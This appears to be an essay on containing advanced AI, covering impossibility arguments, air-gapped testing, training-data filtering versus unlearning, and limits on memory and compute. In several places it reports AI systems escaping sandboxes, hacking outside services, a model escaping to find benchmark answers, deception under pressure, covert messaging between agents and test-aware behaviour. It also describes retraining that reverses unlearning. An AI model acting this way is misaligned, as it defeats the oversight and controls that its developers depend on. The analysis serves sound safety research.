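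Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and use their phones every day without disaster, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligent system. Their doubt is reasonable, because most confidence in ordinary software comes from experience with programs that do not adapt to the tests they face. However, the doubt rests on a lack of experience, and the theorem adds little support for it.

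### The claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that the control problem has no complete solution and that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which would never be completely safe. He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", which covers a system's aims as well as its confinement. He considers plain obedience insufficient because orders can be ambiguous or contradict each other.

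Part of his case is that computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, but he knew of no proof or even rigorous argument that this one can be. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks people will eventually have to face it. He accepts that simpler systems, such as a program that only plays noughts and crosses, can be fully controlled.

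The lack of a proof that a problem is solvable does not show that it is unsolvable, and Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from Yudkowsky on this point. The claim that safe AI is theoretically impossible covers every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky says that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that," and that he has only ever used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy aims for the first, but such a proof can depend heavily on its axioms. The proof from the halting problem, for example, assumes a checker that must be right about every program, and it no longer applies if the checker is allowed to refuse.

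Yampolskiy's strongest point is that a small risk may still be too large when everything could be lost. For existential risks, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". If an isolated system has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over fifty years is about 39%. If better isolation reduces the annual risk to 0.1%, the fifty-year chance falls to about 5%. He is right that neither figure is acceptable if the catastrophe is human extinction, but it is hard not to call so large a reduction partial safety. These figures assume a constant annual risk. The risk would rise if the isolated system were becoming more capable, and fall if people used the time to find a better method.

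Chalmers and Bostrom similarly think of isolation as a temporary measure. Yampolskiy largely agrees, describing methods that limit what a system can do as "at best temporary safety measures". He disagrees with them over whether anything better will be ready when isolation fails.

### Air-gapped testing

OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). It later said the agents had compromised four services in all (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

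Security specialists told Alspach that companies may now need to test their most capable models behind a true air gap, on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or to other computer systems. Ordinary network restrictions leave a connection in place and use software to control it, so they work only if that software does. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, said that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore".

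The specialists stand to gain from this advice, since they work for companies that sell security products and services, one of which runs a centre where customers can test AI models. But people inside the AI companies also support the idea. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring air-gapped networks or similar isolation for certain tests and uses of automated AI researchers. Besides containing systems that try to escape human control, this would make it harder for a model's weights or sensitive research results to leave the company.

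An air gap makes tests less realistic. Agents behind one cannot use live websites or download software, so the testers have to supply copies of everything a task requires. The agents might behave differently on the real internet, or recognise that the copies are part of a test. An air gap also does not solve Lampson's problem, because people still have to bring files in and take results out. They can inspect a short table of scores much more thoroughly than a large program the agents wrote.

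The protection also ends when the company connects the model to the internet to sell it. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that AI companies can no longer guarantee their current systems will contain their agents, and that researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

A large AI company could probably test a model behind an air gap for a few weeks before release. Isolating the AI agents that do its research would be much harder. They need the company's code, its data and a large share of its chips, so the air gap would have to surround much of the company.

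## Limiting the data an AI can learn from and read

An air gap limits what an AI system can reach while it is running, but not what it has already learned. A model trained on much of the public internet has read a lot about computer networks, human psychology and AI research. Bostrom's idea of stunting therefore includes limiting a system's information as well as its hardware.

More and better training data makes models more capable, so a shortage of it could slow the feedback loop that might drive an intelligence explosion. Data can also help a system act on the world. Knowing what software a computer runs and where that software is weak would help a system break out of it, and knowing about people would help it persuade an employee. A system that could read its own code, weights and training records would have much of what it needed to improve itself or build a successor.

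A company can limit what a model trains on, what it can look up while running, and what it can learn about itself. Each limit can fail even if the others work. A system can still read a document that was kept out of its training data if it can find the document online, and disconnecting it from the internet does not remove what it already learned in training.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering means removing dangerous material before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on knowledge related to biological weapons. The team trained several language models from scratch, using different filters. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and each trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

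Hundreds of millions of documents are too many for people to read, so the filter was automated, with two stages. First, a program searched for technical terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small AI classifier could then sort the rest by their meaning. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

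The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. In the data for the final phase of training, the list flagged 9.4% of documents, but the classifier would have removed only 5.0%, so nearly half of what the strict filter discarded there was probably harmless.

To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about topics such as modifying viruses. A model can score 46% on the standard set by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their scores for general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

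These results come from small models, and the questions test fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The results do not show how much a model could help someone trying to make a weapon.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, so a company can apply it to an existing model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading unlearning method called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking adds small sets of new weights at several points in the network, then trains them to scramble how the model processes dangerous text without changing how it processes harmless text.

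The two methods performed about equally well in ordinary tests, but not when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge.

| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| More training, on Wikipedia text | Resists | Soon fails |
| More training, on dangerous biology, for up to 10,000 steps | Largely resists | Fails much sooner |
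| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Resists |
| More training on dangerous biology and a supplied passage | Fails | Fails |

Training on the Wikipedia text undid the circuit breaking, even though the text was not about dangerous biology. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, where small changes could uncover it. A model trained on filtered data has much less of this knowledge to uncover.

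Even the longest attack used only 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and took about 17 hours on two AI chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who could do this could easily continue for longer. They think attackers would find it harder to get suitable text, since the collection used in the study came from a project whose data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

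They also tried training the models on biology documents that another AI model had rewritten to include errors. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Researchers now generally regard filtering the training data as the safeguard that is hardest to remove from a model once anyone can download it. They rank unlearning lower because even the best methods tend to fail after a few hundred steps of retraining by an attacker. But nobody yet knows which abilities filtering can prevent, and finding out is slow and expensive because each experiment requires training another model.

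### Filtering a much larger model

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, after which it could not monitor users or withdraw the model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning practice tasks, but kept general programming.

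Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot then tested the effect of the removal on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It removed about a quarter of the improvement when measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which gives more weight to gains near 100%.

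Government tests also found a large improvement. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of K3 by British and American government institutes in July 2026. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The British institute later tested K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

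Filtering probably had a smaller effect here partly because the model started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training.

How well filtering works may also depend on the kind of ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a small share of its training documents. They do not expect it to work as well for general tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as producing abusive text. Hacking requires knowledge, but it also depends on skill at reading and writing programs, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. A model with that skill can work out an attack it has never read about by studying the source code.

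AI research is probably more like hacking than virology in this respect. It relies on programming, mathematics and interpreting experiments, which are all useful for other work. A company could remove papers about training methods, but removing the underlying skills would make the model much less valuable. Filtering is therefore better at denying a system particular dangerous facts than at stopping it from helping to build its successor.

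Moonshot said only that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It reported that the rival open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. That is lower than the unfiltered Kimi's score but higher than the released version's.

### Working out what is missing

An AI system may be able to infer what a withheld document contains from other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with five tasks. In one, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning first.

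The distances are enough to locate the unknown city because each one places it on a circle around a known city. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance shows which is correct. No single distance identifies the city, so a filter that checked each document separately would remove none of them.

The models were unreliable at this, especially smaller ones when the patterns were complicated. More capable models will presumably do better, but they can infer only what the evidence determines. No model, however intelligent, can deduce a randomly chosen password from unrelated documents. The same applies to many facts in biology. A model might list several changes to a virus that could have a certain effect, but someone might have to run an experiment to find out which ones do.

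More precise filters could leave fewer clues behind. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This gave a better trade-off between blocking dangerous abilities and preserving useful ones, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. However, the paper leaves models above 7 billion weights to future work and advises against using filtering as the only safeguard. Its classifier also recognises text about a dangerous subject, which is not always the text that makes a model better at a dangerous task. Ordinary programming lessons, for example, can improve a model's hacking ability.

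Developers who are short of data may also be reluctant to filter it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studies filters for low-quality text when compute is plentiful but data is scarce. It reports that filters that help in small training runs may eventually do worse than no filter in large ones. This result concerns junk text, and a company might willingly give up a small number of documents about weapons. But a crude filter also discards harmless documents, and losing those would matter more as data ran short. Rival companies could reduce this loss by sharing good filters for the most dangerous material, since none of them benefits from having that material.

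### What a system can look up

Filtering a system's training data may achieve very little if the system can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary, because they could read and use facts they had never learned in training.

O'Brien and colleagues offer some reassurance, because a person who can find dangerous information with a search tool gains little from having a model find it. But this applies only when the danger comes from the person. If the system itself has aims its makers did not intend, the system's own ability to find the information matters.

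A system may look for withheld information for ordinary reasons. Constantin reports that in August 2026, K3 escaped from a test environment to find the answers to a benchmark online. Its makers had not asked it to escape, but the answers would have helped it get a high score.

A system that can search the live internet can also send information out, since every query reaches somebody else's computer. A company can avoid this by giving the system an offline copy of selected pages, as testers behind an air gap already have to do. The copy will be incomplete and soon out of date, but the company can check what is in it.

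For models that a company runs on its own machines, O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing dangerous knowledge in a separate database instead of in the weights. The model could search the database only when working for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The company could log each search and withdraw access immediately, whereas it cannot easily remove knowledge from the weights for one user and keep it for another. Deciding whom to trust is difficult, particularly when a trusted user hands the work to an AI agent.

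An automated AI researcher is a harder case, because it needs much of the information that containment would deny it. It cannot improve a training method without knowing how the current one works and what happened in earlier experiments. An agent working on safety might need to read about how AI systems deceive their testers. Moonshot makes a similar argument about hacking. According to AsiaOne, it says open-weight models can help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, including neglected older systems.

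A company can still apply the rule of least privilege. An agent testing a new training method does not need employees' private messages, customers' records or a map of the office network. Withholding these would make it harder for the agent to manipulate people or move between computers, and would hardly affect its research.

### What a system can learn about itself

An agent that could copy the file containing its own weights might be able to run itself somewhere else. A company can stop the agent from opening this file without affecting most of its work, because the program that runs the model loads the weights, while the model itself receives text or other input.

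Letting an agent change the weights is even more dangerous, because it could then retrain the model at will, much like someone who had downloaded an open-weight model. The agent might restore knowledge that its makers had filtered out, if it could find the right text and a few chips. It might also undo unlearning by accident, since training on Wikipedia was enough to reverse circuit breaking.

Training records are useful to an AI researcher because they show which methods worked. They may also reveal how the company tests for deception or sabotage, and a system that knew this could choose to behave well only when it expected a test. Today's models can often tell when people are testing them. Companies can keep the details of future tests out of the training data and the files their agents can read, but they cannot make a model forget every public description of how such tests work.

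These limits do more to stop a system from modifying itself than to stop it from helping to build another. An agent without access to its own weights can still invent a better training method and give it to the company's staff, which is enough to sustain the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. To prevent this, the company would have to keep its agents out of all AI research, and would lose the faster progress that made them attractive.

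A possible compromise is to divide the information among several agents. One could work on the training data, another on the network's design and a third on the code that runs experiments, so that none had the complete recipe. The company would then have to control their shared files and any notes they left for later sessions. This could be difficult, since agents that were supposed to be separate in OpenAI's July 2026 tests found a way to exchange messages.

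### Time for people to respond

A limit that eventually fails can still be useful if it gives people time to prepare. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and its later results suggest that this gap has broadly held. AISI sees the gap as advance warning of when anyone will be able to use such abilities without the safeguards on closed models. Software companies can use those months to find and fix weaknesses.

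Filtering can add to that notice, but it probably did not add much in Kimi's case. K3.1 Pro appeared about three months after K3. If hacking ability rose steadily over that period, the 9.5 points that filtering removed correspond to about two weeks of progress, or between three and four weeks if the logarithm of the odds is the better measure. The estimate is crude because Moonshot tested only three versions and another company might improve at a different rate. Filtering from the start of training might have produced a longer delay.

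During an intelligence explosion, the same filter would provide even less time. At ten times the pace, two to four weeks of progress would take about two days, which is hardly enough to repair one serious flaw in widely used software. Withholding facts that can come only from physical experiments might work for longer. An isolated system could not recover those facts just by thinking faster, because someone outside would have to do the experiments and tell it the results.

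## Limiting an AI's memory and computing power

Bostrom's idea of stunting also includes limiting a system's hardware. Operators could give it less memory, a slower processor or fewer chips. These limits would restrict everything the system does, including any work on its own successor, while withholding a dangerous fact blocks only one ability.

### What memory adds to self-improvement

An agent without a record of earlier sessions could spend a week on a training method that fails, then try it again the next week. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a system gains by building on its earlier work. They made a self-improving program around a language model with fixed weights. One part of the program does the tasks, and another part rewrites the whole program, including itself. The system tests each new version and adds it to an archive, and later rewrites can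 start from any archived version.

The tasks included predicting which papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the median score on the papers had risen from 0 to 0.71, although the first version scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The program also added a persistent memory that its designers had not included. In one entry of a few lines, it recorded that version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine their strengths.

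When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each version replaced the last, the median score on the papers stayed at 0. The score on the robot task reached only 0.12, down from 0.37 with the archive. Programs that developed on these two tasks were also better at improving on a third, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best graders they produced scored 0.63, while the best from the original program scored 0. Zhang and colleagues credit this partly to the memory the programs had acquired, but they did not test memory separately. They also caution that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

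Memory also lets copies of a model learn from each other. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can share. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and updates the agents' memories. Every copy that reads the same file can then use a lesson from one agent's work. A lasting record also lets an agent follow a plan that takes much longer than one session.

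| Limit | Carrying results to the next round | Holding long plans | Sharing lessons between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total storage | Little effect, because notes are small | Little effect | Little effect |
| Working memory (what the system can use at once) | Harder, but it can reread notes in parts | Harder, because less of the plan fits | Slower |
| Persistent memory | Blocked, unless people or code carry the results | Blocked beyond one session | Blocked, except by direct messages |
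| Processing speed | Slower | Slower | Slower |

Even a complete ban on persistent memory would leave other ways to carry results forward. The archive in *Hyperagents*, for example, holds programs rather than notes. In an AI company, a better training method survives in the code and in the next model's weights, even if the agent that invented it has no record of doing so. Under a ban, the company would mainly lose knowledge that never gets into the code, such as which ideas failed and why.

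### Human limits as a ceiling

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) contains the most explicit proposal for limiting hardware. It proposes giving an AI roughly the limits of a human brain, or tighter ones, to keep it from becoming superintelligent. The term "artificial stupidity" already referred to deliberate mistakes by machines, such as a chatbot's typing errors or a video-game enemy missing its first shot to give the player time to react.

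Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate that the brain can store at most 10¹⁵ bits, counting one bit for each connection between neurons. They recommend far less for a machine, about 10 megabytes, because it might organise information much more concisely. They consider anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe because the system could store a copy of Wikipedia, whose compressed text took up about 12 gigabytes.

The target comes from a doubtful reading of Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In the quoted passage, Turing wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, to pass as human in conversation. He mentioned 10⁷ as an amount engineers could already build. He was also counting in bits, so 10⁷ is only 1.25 megabytes.

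People can keep only about seven items in mind at once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would therefore give the machine a working memory with room for two or three pointers, each leading to a chunk of information in long-term storage. The machine would retrieve data more slowly than a person and take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes. They admit it is hard to say how fast the brain retrieves information, so they give no figure for this speed limit.

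Trazzi and Yampolskiy do not think a cap on an AI's operations per second would be enough. One estimate puts the brain's maximum at 10¹⁷, but evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think, so a machine might do more with fewer operations. Slow hardware also prevents only what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, a mind that works like a human one but much faster. A slow machine could still think better than people do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore want the AI's design to resemble the brain closely enough for a comparison with human limits to make sense.

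Their software limits are less convincing. They would forbid the machine to rewrite its own code, or encrypt the code to make this harder. They argue that a machine of human intelligence could not talk people into changing the code for it, but human fraudsters talk people into worse things every day. They also suggest giving the machine human biases. One is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a task will take. This is supposed to stop the machine from planning a takeover, but people with the same bias have carried out many successful coups. Another bias, conservatism, would make the machine keep its original values, which helps only if those values were good.

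Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge several limitations. Their proposal assumes that the first AI with general intelligence will imitate the brain using neural networks. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may conflict with letting people correct the machine. A system this heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent. Nobody could build a safe superintelligence from this design, so at best it would postpone that problem.

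### The storage limits in 2026

Today's language models offer a way to test the two storage figures. Engineers can compress a model to 4 bits per weight by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows the result for models of different sizes.

| Model | Weights | Storage at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest that fits the 10-megabyte target | 20 million | 10 megabytes |
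| GPT-2 (2019), largest version | 1.5 billion | 0.75 gigabytes |
| Models in the *Deep Ignorance* filtering study | 6.9 billion | 3.5 gigabytes |
| A 14-billion-weight model | 14 billion | 7 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | about 2.8 trillion | about 1,400 gigabytes |

The 10-gigabyte limit would exclude the most capable models but allow a 14-billion-weight one, with 3 gigabytes to spare. Microsoft released a model of that size, Phi-4, in December 2024, and it could already write short programs and solve competition mathematics problems, so the limit is too loose to exclude models that are useful for programming. The 10-megabyte target would exclude any language model that people would want, and even the weak GPT-2.

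Having enough memory to store Wikipedia is also a poor test of whether an AI is dangerous. Phones that can hold a copy are not superintelligent, and an AI with internet access can read Wikipedia without storing any of it.

Any fixed storage limit also becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms fit more ability into the same space. Suppose the storage needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After five years, a 10-gigabyte system could do what once took 320 gigabytes. If AI research sped up tenfold, the same change would take six months. Facts are harder to compress than this, since 10 gigabytes can hold only so many of them, but a system that can look facts up does not need to store them. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would outlaw previously legal systems.

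### An agent's record of its own past

What a system remembers may matter more than how much it can store. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated* (DeChant, 2025) focuses on episodic memory, which is memory of events in an agent's own past. A person uses episodic memory to recall a trip to Paris, but not to recall that Paris is the capital of France.

DeChant's first concern is deception, because an AI that deceives people over a long period has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. In an experiment DeChant cites, researchers pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal in a simulation. It used strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. The scratchpad was a crude, short-term memory, so this is weak evidence about records that last for months.

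An agent could also retain information that its users would rather it forgot, and companies or governments could then obtain that information. Its behaviour might become less predictable too, since nobody can know in advance what it will experience or how it will use those experiences. DeChant imagines a household robot that watches its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the robot later has to bake cookies, it goes to the neighbour's flat for sugar without having learned that it must ask permission first.

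The remaining risk is that the agent becomes more situationally aware, meaning it knows more about its own circumstances. An agent that remembered earlier safety audits could learn when they tend to happen or what they contain, and behave differently during them.

The same memories could also make an agent safer. Nobody can watch everything a long-running agent does, but people could search its memories, ask questions about them and compare episodes. They could also remove bad examples and add good ones for the agent to use in later plans. DeChant also points out that an agent's history is unusually easy to withhold from it because that history is not on the public internet.

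Much of this oversight does not require the agent to read its own record. A company could keep full logs for the people who monitor an agent and have the agent start each session without memories. The agent would then have no record of past audits to study, but it also could not learn from its mistakes.

### How agents use memory in 2026

Rijo's *Agent memory* (2026) describes persistent memory in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in coding agents, and in services that Amazon and Cloudflare sell to companies building their own agents. The stored records can be very small. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, loads up to 25 kilobytes of its own notes at the start of each session. Even the 10-megabyte target is 400 times that size, so a storage limit that allows a useful model would hardly affect this kind of memory.

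DeChant proposed four principles for making episodic memory safer. The table compares them with the memory features for Claude agents that Anthropic and Rijo describe.

| Principle | Claude agents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| People can interpret the memories | Largely met: agents store memories as files that people can open |
| Users can add or delete memories | Met for developers, who can also restore earlier versions |
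| People can separate the memories from the rest of the system | Met: developers can export the files |
| Agents cannot edit their memories | Not met by default: agents can change and delete files, though developers can make a store read-only |

DeChant worries that an agent able to edit its memories could get a higher reward by changing the record of its work instead of doing better work. Anthropic keeps an audit log of every memory change, which should make such tampering easier to catch, as long as the agent cannot alter the log and somebody checks it. A process called dreaming can also rewrite memories automatically, although developers can choose to review the changes first.

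Memories can cause trouble even if no one tampers with them. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes how routine work can make access to passwords and similar secrets seem normal to an agent, while accumulated notes dilute the cues to protect them. The effect is hard to measure. In one stream of emails, the measured trend rose for agents both with and without memory, so the emails themselves were responsible. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on two problems. The median model failed 53% of the tests of whether it brought up memories where they did not belong, and 97% of the tests of whether it let memories reinforce a user's biases. The tests target these problems, so failure rates in everyday use could be much lower.

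Research on AI memory has concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors or discarding it, according to a survey of 435 works by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (*Always-On Agents*, 2026). Information can also survive deletion, for example in a summary made from the deleted record. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends keeping persistent memory to a minimum and in a form that people can review and revoke.

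### Learning that changes the weights

People can open or delete a memory file because it is separate from the model. In continual learning, a deployed system keeps updating the model itself as it gains experience, so there may be no separate memory to delete. DeChant warns that memories spread throughout a model would be hard to remove, since methods for making models forget their training data are still unreliable.

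*Position* (2026) argues that deployed systems should keep learning anyway, because a fixed system either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to intervene, and both carry safety risks. But *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warns that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, much as ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking in the filtering study.

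Companies can avoid part of this problem by updating models at intervals and testing each new version before release. A system that learned continuously would have no fixed version to test. By the end of an assessment as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, it might behave quite differently than it did at the start. Limits on persistent memory therefore need to be combined with a rule about when the model's weights may change.

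### Limits on speed and compute

A compute cap on a single system is easy to get around by running more systems. Chan and colleagues' estimate implies that OpenAI's hardware could still run roughly 20 million agents if a rule limited each to about one researcher's worth of work a day. Trazzi and Yampolskiy mention Bostrom's idea of a collective superintelligence, in which many lesser minds together far outperform any existing system. A cap on each agent would not prevent such a collective from forming. A better rule would cap the total compute of all the agents that work together, but regulators would have to decide which agents count as one system. Agents that write to the same memory store should probably count as one.

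A cap on total compute also weakens as software improves. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold each year, as Tadepalli estimates, the same chips could do nearly 100 times as much work after five years. Holding compute constant would therefore not rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion. A much lower cap could still slow research by leaving fewer chips for agents and experiments.

Limiting a system's speed gives people more time to check each action, which partly answers Vinge's worry about confining a much faster mind. The resulting delay depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose an agent spends one hour thinking and nine hours waiting for a training run. At half its usual thinking speed, it would finish in eleven hours instead of ten. An agent that spent all ten hours writing code would need twenty. Where long experiments already hold research back, a speed limit therefore adds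 little delay, which makes it easier to accept but less useful for slowing research.

Some limits still allow useful research. Zhang and colleagues ran their self-improving program in a restricted environment with caps on time, memory and compute, and it still improved. They warn that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible as systems grow more capable.

### What the limits cost

Companies have strong reasons to give their agents more memory. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, reports that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, at 27% lower cost. These figures come from a customer testimonial on the website of Anthropic, which sells the memory feature, so they probably show memory at its best. But even a much smaller gain would put a company that banned memory at a disadvantage.

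Memory has also become a way to win customers from rivals. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool Google launched in March 2026 to move users' stored memories from other AI assistants into Gemini. A company that stopped keeping memories would give its users another reason to switch.

More memory does not always improve performance, though. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that kept adding to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Clearing old material also helped in an internal Anthropic test reported by Rijo. Automatically clearing it from the context window improved performance by 29%, and combining this with a memory tool improved performance by 39%. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to delete stale or irrelevant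 notes, and they may accept safety rules that help them do so.

AI companies have less reason to delete notes that work, and those same notes would help an AI system improve its successor. As a compromise, people could approve each note before another session uses it. If 1,000 agents each wrote ten notes a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers, which a large AI company could easily afford. With a million agents it would need about 21,000, and a competitor that skipped the reviews would save their salaries and pass on its agents' lessons sooner.

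A rule that applied to every company would remove this advantage if regulators could enforce it. They could count the chips in data centres, but a useful set of notes can fit in a 25-kilobyte file, which is much easier to hide.
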